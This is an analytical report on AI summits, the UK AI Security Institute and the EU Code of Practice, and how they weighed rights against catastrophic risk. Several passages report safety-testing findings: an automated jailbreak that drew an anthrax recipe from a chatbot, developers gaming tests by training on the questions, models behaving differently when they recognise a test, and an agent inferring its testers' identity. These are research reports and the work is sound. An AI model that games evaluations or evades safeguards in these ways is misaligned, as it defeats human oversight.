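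Nolan and Maryam's most specific charge is that Britain and the United States were among the states trying to exclude the private sector from a binding treaty on AI and human rights and to add loopholes for national security. The treaty was being negotiated at the time by the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. They asked whether the summit was another distraction that produced non-binding policy while companies carried on unregulated. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that Britain "welcomed" the treaty talks. If Amnesty is right about the negotiations, Britain supported the talks in a summit paper while trying to weaken the binding text. But Nolan and Maryam give no evidence that the summit made it easier to weaken the treaty.

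The chair's summary also shows that about 150 participants discussed far more than extinction. Some said that AI's effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants raised discrimination, election interference and crime, and the summary describes work on frontier risks and work on existing harms as "not mutually exclusive". Several wanted voluntary commitments to become legal duties eventually, and others suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them. The host government wrote the summary and had an interest in making the talks look broad. However, civil society participants published their own statement on the first day asking for regulation of well-established harms, so existing harms did come up.

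Jeni Tennison runs Connected by Data, which helped to coordinate the letter that called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. She has since become less critical of it. In *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, written for the Deccan Herald after the Delhi summit, she still calls Bletchley exclusive. But she thinks it came closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies, and to bringing AI's promoters face to face with their critics. She also thinks the chair's summary shows the influence of the few civil society guests.

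### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit continued the work on frontier safety and is best known for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by technology companies. Statements on Seoul by the main European groups are hard to find, but this does not mean that they approved of it. ARTICLE 19 later called Bletchley "the last AI Summit" before Paris, although Seoul came between them.

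Deshmukh and colleagues make the criticism one would expect from the groups. They write that the Bletchley and Seoul texts deal with a narrow band of future risks from the most advanced systems, and cover labour, competition and children's online safety in much less detail. They also think voluntary schemes create an illusion of progress while companies continue as before.

People worried about frontier risks were dissatisfied too, despite the focus on safety. The day before the summit, 25 leading AI scientists published a paper in *Science*. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), they said governments had made too little progress in the six months since Bletchley. These scientists could largely have shared the rights groups' complaint that governments preferred statements to obligations.

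### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include public-interest AI and the environment. The official statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, describes an approach that would enable AI to be "human rights based", ethical and safe. The agenda and statement covered much of what the letter to Sunak had asked for, at least in wording.

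Access Now's *AI Action Summit* thanks the French government for its leadership and says the official statement had the right intentions, but calls the statement "devoid of tangible action due to current geopolitics". It says the summit focused on rapid innovation and gave no meaningful space to a full view of the risks or to safeguards based on international human rights law. A week before the summit, Google had changed its ethical guidelines, which had previously ruled out AI for surveillance and weapons. Access Now saw this as an example of why governments needed binding rules, at a time when many politicians were calling for deregulation.

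Access Now concluded that the Paris summit had fallen below a standard governments had already agreed on at the United Nations. In the previous 18 months, the General Assembly had stated in several resolutions that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system, and had opposed systems that cannot be operated in line with international human rights law. This objection is stronger than a general wish for more rights language because it relies on positions governments had already taken. But General Assembly resolutions, like summit statements, are not binding, so meeting this standard would not have given anyone a new enforceable right.

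Access Now's view of participation was more mixed. It attended the main summit, as did some of its partners, particularly from the EU, which was a clear improvement for a group that was not on Bletchley's guest list. But it complained that the hosts had invited few organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America and had given technology companies the most prominence. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that they consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Amnesty International Ireland carried a statement that acknowledged France's effort but called the role of human rights activists in the main agenda "wholly inadequate".

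Access Now welcomed one result of the summit, a new foundation for public-interest AI called Current AI, and asked it to support groups that work with marginalised people. The foundation started with €400 million over five years. Tennison compares this with the more than $200 billion that investors put into AI in 2025. One year's share of the foundation's money would be about 0.04% of that amount. Access Now was less impressed by the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI, because it was non-binding and had no funding.

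ARTICLE 19 was harsher in *AI Summit* (2025), which describes "an uncritical embrace of AI's potential" and a flood of investment announcements. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, roughly 270 times Current AI's budget. Ursula von der Leyen launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

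ARTICLE 19 also compared the Paris summit unfavourably with Bletchley. The 2023 Bletchley declaration had warned of significant risks and the urgency of dealing with them, but in Paris, ARTICLE 19 wrote, leaders such as von der Leyen were almost entirely positive about AI and hardly discussed its risks. The group saw a growing belief in the EU that regulation stifles innovation, and feared that governments would enforce the new AI Act less strictly. That fear was reasonable, since the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems the following year.

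In the statement, ARTICLE 19 even borrows the vocabulary of its former opponents, saying that "prioritising AI safety, grounded in human rights, is a must". The harms it has in mind are discrimination, exploitative supply chains and environmental damage, not extinction. Still, after objecting to a summit about safety in 2023, the group was now objecting that a later summit paid safety too little attention.

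ARTICLE 19 also says the Paris summit concentrated on private companies' use of AI and neglected public bodies, although some of the most serious dangers arise in law enforcement, welfare and migration. This criticism resembles its statement on Bletchley, where governments also left out their own conduct.

In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, AlgorithmWatch argues that the summit could have challenged the "bigger-is-better" thinking of large technology companies but failed to. The group prefers targeted, more sustainable tools to massive general-purpose models controlled by a few companies. Its objection applies to the frontier-safety and investment agendas alike, because both assume that someone will keep building such models.

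Other organisations had asked for more than a better summit. A joint statement of 5 February, in Nigdy Więcej's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025), called for binding frameworks and criticised European companies for profiting from surveillance exports. Amnesty was among its first signatories. The statement says people should be able to shape the development of AI "or reject it", a choice none of the four summits offered.

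### Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the series outside the richer countries. India promised to give poorer countries a voice and to spread access to computing power, data and skills. In *Trust in What We See* (2026), WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, called this "a welcome shift" away from catastrophic risk. It said civil society had long supported these priorities, but that a development plan was incomplete without a human rights framework. WITNESS also describes the Paris summit as dominated by catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with ARTICLE 19's account that leaders there barely mentioned risks.

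In Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas contrasted the speeches in Delhi with India's use of AI. Amnesty had investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad in 2021, and in 2024 it documented how an automated system in the state of Telangana denied thousands of people help with food, income and housing. Guevara Rosas said world leaders had praised India's technological progress and "papered over" such problems.

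She then extended the criticism to the whole series of summits, which she said had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". In her view, the gap between state action and an increasingly powerful industry had grown at each one, and the summits had produced soft governance and closer alliances between governments and companies. Amnesty had attacked "alarmist narratives" about existential threats in 2023, but in 2026 it criticised a race for power and economic growth and did not mention existential risk.

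Access Now and Global Partners Digital, another rights group, organised a session on the official agenda about how large language models and AI agents affect cybersecurity, privacy, encryption and essential services (Access Now, 2026). The panel included Denmark's technology ambassador, an executive of the messaging service Signal and an analyst from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The evening before, Access Now held an event with AI Now and the Aapti Institute to discuss what the official sessions were leaving out.

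Access Now got a place on the programme with a topic that also matters to safety advocates, the security of advanced AI systems, and used it to talk about privacy and encryption. This suggests that the subject of risk can help rights groups get into a summit as well as compete with their own subjects, but one session among many is weak evidence.

Attending did not necessarily bring influence. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, report that the summit recorded 600,000 participants, about 4,000 times as many as Bletchley, but still faced criticism for physically excluding civil society. Tennison, who attended, writes that on the most important day the organisers kept most attendees out of a programme that left no time for dialogue or dissent. She adds that they put women on panels at the last minute.

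The final text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not mention human rights, bias, discrimination or privacy. It mentions safety or risk only in a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", which recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. All 27 EU countries and the EU itself endorsed the declaration, although they had written fundamental rights into the AI Act.

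The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials sent to EU delegations on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version and already lacks any reference to rights. EU governments therefore had time to notice the omission before the summit opened. If any of them pushed to include rights, they had failed by then.

The programme had a similar slant. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* reports a rough keyword count of the agenda, in which terms such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout and human-rights language was sparse. It also notes that company heads had their own round table, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing of similar rank.

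### Did rights gain room when safety lost it?

Judging by the declarations, the summits did not put more emphasis on rights as they put less on safety. The table compares the final texts of the three summits whose emphases differed most.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme in the summit's name | Safety | Action | Impact |
| Human rights | Three mentions, plus bias and privacy | AI to be "human rights based" | No mention |
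| Safety and risk | Potential for catastrophic harm | AI to be "safe" | Security only |
| US and UK endorsed the text | Yes | No | Yes |

By 2026 both catastrophic risk and rights had vanished from the official text. The two subjects seem to have risen and fallen together, which counts against the version of the distraction claim that treats governments' attention as fixed. A plausible explanation is that both give governments grounds to restrain companies, and a government that wants to attract investment has little reason to do so.

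The Paris summit gave more attention to the environment and to AI in the public interest, and the Delhi summit gave more to workers' skills and poorer countries' access to computing power. A defender of the distraction claim can fairly cite this added attention to present concerns. But the summits mostly addressed these subjects through voluntary projects that ask very little of companies or police forces. Discrimination and surveillance, the harms at the centre of the groups' work, did not benefit from this attention.

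The complaint about invitations also shows that extinction warnings can't be the main reason civil society has so little influence at these events, because critics made it about both a closed meeting of 150 people on catastrophic risk and an enormous trade fair for AI. Governments have other motives for keeping rights groups at a distance. Britain, France and India all wanted to present themselves as good places for AI companies, and ARTICLE 19 and Amnesty were ready to ask two of them about facial recognition.

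Four summits are too few to prove much, and several things changed at once. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before Paris, and his vice president, J. D. Vance, gave the summit's most prominent speech. The United States was openly hostile to European regulation. European governments had begun to worry about falling behind in AI, and each host had its own ambitions. Rights might have disappeared from the declarations for these reasons even if no one had discussed catastrophe at Bletchley.

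The number of signatories also grew, from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley to 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency at Delhi. A declaration that Russia, Iran and Myanmar have to accept will probably contain less about human rights. This can't be the whole explanation, because China and Saudi Arabia accepted the Bletchley text with its three references to human rights.

A supporter of the groups could also argue that the first summit influenced the later ones. Leaders who heard at Bletchley that AI might be powerful enough to threaten civilisation may have concluded that their own countries should own some of it. None of the groups' statements offers evidence for this, and ChatGPT's success gave governments a simpler reason to invest. But comparing the summits shows only the order of events, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

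Declarations are also a poor measure of what governments do. The Bletchley text mentions privacy, yet the British government was encouraging more use of facial recognition at the time. Records of how long ministers spent on each subject, or drafts showing deleted references to rights, would be better evidence, but hosts do not usually publish either.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities is trustworthy, responsible and safe use, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* calls for an open, rights-focused meeting with an agenda that civil society helps to set. AlgorithmWatch has a sister organisation in Zurich that can lobby the host directly. Tennison hopes that Swiss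 neutrality and experience with referendums will help, but warns that preparations have to start early because last-minute planning at every earlier summit left no room for real negotiation. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

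## What do the groups find wrong with AI safety institutes?

The critics mostly accept that governments should test advanced AI models. They object that safety institutes test models in a laboratory rather than where people use them, depend on the companies whose products they examine, and cannot stop a model's release. The most detailed criticism comes from two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York. Among Europe's digital-rights groups, AlgorithmWatch has raised a different objection, about where the money goes.

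### How the British institute works

Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It is part of the government's science and technology department. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) says it tests models by asking them large sets of questions and having experts try to break their safeguards. It also compares what people can do with a model's help with what they can do using an ordinary internet search. In other tests, it gives models tools such as a web browser and watches what the models do on their own.

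Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute examine their newest models before release. It tests some models before release and others afterwards, choosing them partly by how much computing power went into their training. It gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. It keeps its methods confidential because a company that knew them could prepare a model to pass. The institute describes itself as "not a regulator", does not certify any model as safe, and leaves release decisions to the company.

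The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test. Four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, but its researchers get no information about how companies train their models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive only about $10 million this year.

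Other governments have copied the British model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say that Britain often helped set them up. In 2024, governments agreed to link the institutes in an international network, and the British institute shares research findings with the network.

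### Three conditions from Bletchley

Twelve of the civil society participants at Bletchley issued a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published. It did not oppose new institutes, but it set three conditions for them:

- Researchers should examine AI systems in the places where people use them, and should ask whether a task needs AI at all.
- Research that informs policy should be clearly independent of industry. Regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access to data and models.
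- Governments should not wait for more research before they act on harms they already understand. The signatories thought the evidence already justified compulsory transparency and testing.

Seven organisations signed: AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. Five individuals also signed: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa T. Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who was then at Stanford.

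Most of the statement's signatories are not European digital-rights groups. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Open Rights Group were not on Bletchley's guest list and did not sign, so the statement isn't evidence of their position. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British safety advocate, so at least one organisation concerned with extreme risks accepted the same conditions as critics of the industry.

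AlgorithmWatch objects to funding priorities, not to the quality of the institutes' tests. Its 2025 position paper, by Müller, Spielkamp and Michele Loi, cites the Alignment Project as an example of how the idea that superintelligence is coming attracts money. The British and Canadian institutes, together with companies and philanthropists, support this fund for research on making future AI systems pursue the goals people give them. To support this objection fully, AlgorithmWatch would need to compare the institutes' budgets with those of equality bodies and data-protection authorities.

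Open Rights Group, the most obvious British candidate to comment, does not seem to have said much about the institute or its renaming.

### Laboratory tests and welfare offices

The Ada Lovelace Institute makes the technical case against relying on model tests in *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. The report concludes that tests are useful but cannot by themselves show whether a model is safe for people in real conditions.

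Developers can game a safety institute's tests, for example by training a model on the questions. Small changes to a model can also alter its behaviour unpredictably and even disable its safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which a safety institute tests one version and the public gets another. But the most basic problem is that safety depends on who uses a system, for what, and with which other tools.

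A claimant at the welfare office described earlier could not learn from the institute's results whether she can appeal before her payments stop. The results also could not show the harm from police facial recognition, which depends on whom the police put on the watch list and whether an officer checks a match before stopping someone. The institute would probably never examine a facial recognition system anyway, because it concentrates on the most advanced models.

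Laboratory tests can still reveal some discrimination. In one of its early experiments, the AI Safety Institute asked a language model to give career advice to fictional teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. A school would have good reason to worry about that result, although the experiment could not show whether real teenagers would follow the advice.

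The objection has less force for dangerous knowledge. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, it makes little difference which office bought it. But safety researchers also worry that a model may behave differently in a test than elsewhere. It might behave better if it recognises the test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, despite precautions, an AI agent inside a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators.

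The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the British institute to work with sector regulators and test products where people use them, starting with AI tools the government is trying out. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that Ada researchers still found it difficult to measure harms from AI in public services, and that many checks relied on organisations assessing themselves.

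### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

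Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security. This is only partly true. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Sunak had promised research on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The career-advice experiment shows that the institute had studied bias, even if this was never its main work.

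Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear who would now deal with these harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that the institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned against superficial checks that would clear unsafe systems for defence work.

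Kyle (2025) answered the question about bias ten days later, in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither replaces a public body that tests advanced models for bias.

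The renaming gives the distraction claim some support, because a government explicitly removed a present harm from a public body's focus. But Kyle mainly cited national security and crime, including fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, rather than fear of extinction. He mentions the danger of models acting without human direction only near the end of his letter.

The AI Security Institute still studies some of AI's effects on society. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyber misuse, science that could be used for good or harm, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and the resilience of society. The last two cover manipulation and AI's wider effects on the economy and social life, but discrimination is not one of the six areas. The institute's researchers have also studied 177,000 tools that AI agents use, which goes some way towards examining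 AI outside the laboratory.

### Dependence on the companies

At Bletchley, Kak called the companies' agreement to allow tests "fragile" and said it would remain so until legislators put it into law. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute early access to their latest models.

The institute's access later improved. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

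Then, in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House dropped its request after 17 days, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that tests of the latest models were under way.

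Kak's warning was therefore right, although she was thinking of the companies' business interests, not pressure from Washington. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. Such a law could keep an untested model out of Britain, but it could not easily make an American company defy the US government.

The institute's independence from industry also depends on its staff and partnerships. Many of its staff come from AI companies. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the renaming, and the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Khlaaf argues that safety evaluation must be separate from such partnerships.

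None of this shows that the institute has softened its findings. It reports weaknesses in every system it has tested, and it published its evaluation of Mythos under the model's name. But an institute that needs a company's permission to see the next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company. Much of the institute's research stays private, so outsiders cannot check whether this affects what it publishes.

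### What the tests have found

The best argument for the institutes is that they find things no rights regulator is equipped to look for. A data-protection authority does not normally employ virologists or people who can simulate an attack on a company's network.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises tests of more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. On average, models completed half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. Between 2023 and 2025, models' success rate in simplified tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60%, though the institute had seen no evidence of models trying this spontaneously.

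In a biology experiment, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those with only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but an equality body would never have run this experiment.

The tests can also improve models, because the institute's staff report weaknesses to developers, who try to fix them. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards against certain malicious requests as they did for a model released six months earlier, though the report does not credit the institute with this improvement.

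The AI Security Institute's published work has grown considerably. By spring 2024 it had reported results for four language models, and it has since published the trends report, the Mythos evaluation and a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. In 2026 it found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. However, the trends report does not compare named developers, so readers cannot tell from it whose safeguards are weakest.

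These findings also matter to people rights groups defend. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Amnesty has accused the same department of unfairly targeting disabled people for fraud investigations. Its claimants need protection from both the department's own algorithms and AI-assisted attacks.

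### Testing with and without legal powers

The AI Security Institute may find a danger without being able to stop it, and three years after Bletchley, British law still does not oblige developers to let it test their systems. On 30 November 2026 the institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the Straits Times, they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards.

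The Bletchley participants warned against letting research delay rules. Rules have been delayed, but the institute is not obviously to blame. Governments chose not to legislate, and the institute's findings now give them a stronger reason to legislate. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

The EU instead relies on its AI Office, part of the European Commission, to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. As adopted, the Act let the Commission use its enforcement powers over these models from August 2026.

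| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | By agreement with the company | The Commission can demand it |
| Information about training | Companies do not provide it | The Commission can demand documents |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | None | Yes, through the Commission |
| Fines | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
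| Approval needed before release | No | No |
| Discrimination | Outside its focus since 2025 | Can count as a systemic risk |

The EU's arrangement meets more of the critics' demands, but not all. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with medicines, which a company cannot sell until a regulator approves them, and argues that testing AI means little unless a regulator has a similar power to block its sale. The AI Act does not require such approval for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models do their own evaluations, with guidance from the Code of Practice. Regulators also need skilled staff to use their legal powers, because an official who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous will struggle to justify withdrawing it.

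The AI Office's work on models also does not solve the problems with AI in welfare offices. The Act addresses AI that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits through its duties for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

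## Did the EU's code for advanced models put catastrophic risk ahead of rights?

The final Code of Practice largely put catastrophic risk ahead of rights in its list of compulsory risks. Every provider that signs its safety chapter must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters removed discrimination from the equivalent draft list in March 2025. Signatories must still consider discrimination, but they may conclude that it needs no full assessment.

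The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

### The Act's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

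The drafters relied mainly on the first condition, and rights groups on the second. Suppose a model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower. If thousands of employers use it, the harm to fundamental rights is large and spreads easily. But older and weaker models have the same fault, so it may not be specific to the most advanced capabilities. By contrast, only a very capable model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

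The words "specific to" support the drafters' position. However, the Act's explanatory recital 110 lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk, as *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out. That paper comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), whose European office took part in the drafting. Recitals cannot override a law's articles, but lawmakers are unlikely to have chosen examples they meant the definition to exclude.

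### How the list changed

| Version | Named systemic risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Named |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
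| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must consider it, then decide |

The EU's AI Office published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the draft's six risks. Rights advocates were already dissatisfied. CDT (2024) objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in the description of discrimination. "Large-scale" could exclude small minorities, who most need protection from discrimination, and "illegal" was a problem because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to AI models.

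The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept both words. It gave two examples of discrimination: widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions, and developers building many products that inherit the same illegal pattern. It placed privacy violations, surveillance and sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults in a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration".

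The second draft also gave the criteria for choosing the compulsory risks, including whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it. In December 2024 the drafters evidently thought discrimination was suitable for the list.

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". The list also included free expression, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) called it "shockingly broad". Providers had to define risk tiers, including a level they would treat as unacceptable, only for the four compulsory risks.

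The final text of 10 July 2025 is somewhat better for rights. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out three steps for identifying risks beyond the compulsory four:

1. The provider compiles a list of possible risks. It must draw on five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and sexual-abuse images.
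2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. The possible sources include "discriminatory bias" and a model's disregard for fundamental rights.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, using the three conditions in the Act's definition.

A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can stop after the third step if it concludes that its model's bias is unrelated to the most advanced capabilities, an option it does not have for the four named risks.

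For every risk that a provider identifies as systemic, it has to test the model, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and keep monitoring it after release. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests, and outside evaluators normally have to take part. The provider doesn't have to do any of this for discrimination unless it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk.

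The four named risks cover some violations of rights. Harmful manipulation, for example, includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations, and the text mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. But this category would not help migrants whom a benefits office treats worse because of a biased model, since the office isn't manipulating anybody.

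### Objections to the third draft

In March 2025, civil society groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories of the letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), included ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the children's online rights group 5Rights. EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now did not sign it, but in July all three signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which mentions criticism of industry's heavy influence on the Code.

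The March signatories argued that the new draft let providers select risks when they should be investigating them. The signatories said the draft would also weaken outside evaluations, because evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had identified. Companies that build products on a model would have to find its faults themselves, possibly without the information they needed.

The drafters said they wanted to make compliance easy by following safety frameworks that many AI companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of these frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination.

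This is some of the best evidence for a version of the distraction claim. The drafters modelled the Code on AI companies' voluntary frameworks, which concentrated on extreme dangers, and so risked carrying the frameworks' gaps into the EU's guidance on a binding law. That could happen without anyone intending it, and even if the public remained just as worried about discrimination.

The dispute was not simply between rights groups and safety advocates. The Future Society and Pour Demain, think tanks that work on the governance of advanced AI, signed the letter. In a piece titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops AI models, also complained about the choice of compulsory risks and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

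Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also objected that assessing several risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their view is good evidence of what Parliament's negotiators intended, but the member states also had to agree to the definition.

Reporters Without Borders left the negotiations on 2 April, citing a lack of safeguards for the right to information and the industry's overwhelming influence, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Eunews reported that its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against AI's proven dangers to reliable information. That was too sweeping, because providers still had to assess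 the risk of manipulation. But he had a point about chatbots that misinform people without anyone trying to deceive them, a problem AlgorithmWatch found in its election tests.

### Privileged access for companies

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl examined how the code was drafted in their 30 April 2025 report, *Coded for Privileged Access*. The report relies on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers.

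The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process, but only model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the invited companies, fifteen in all, were American. The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings where they could not speak freely or write comments. They could submit questions in advance, vote for each other's questions and react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said the organisers told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

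Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, and anyone in the process could send written comments. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. But written comments are a poor substitute for a discussion with the drafters, and a small organisation with one employee on the subject has less time to write them than a company with a policy department.

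The most damaging finding is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask governments to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, and the third draft then made it optional. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated, and the change makes it plausible that their lobbying influenced the draft.

The drafters also had a legal argument for the change, so this does not prove that lobbying caused it. The companies did not get everything they wanted, either. An insider told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but CDT found that the third draft strengthened the requirement for it.

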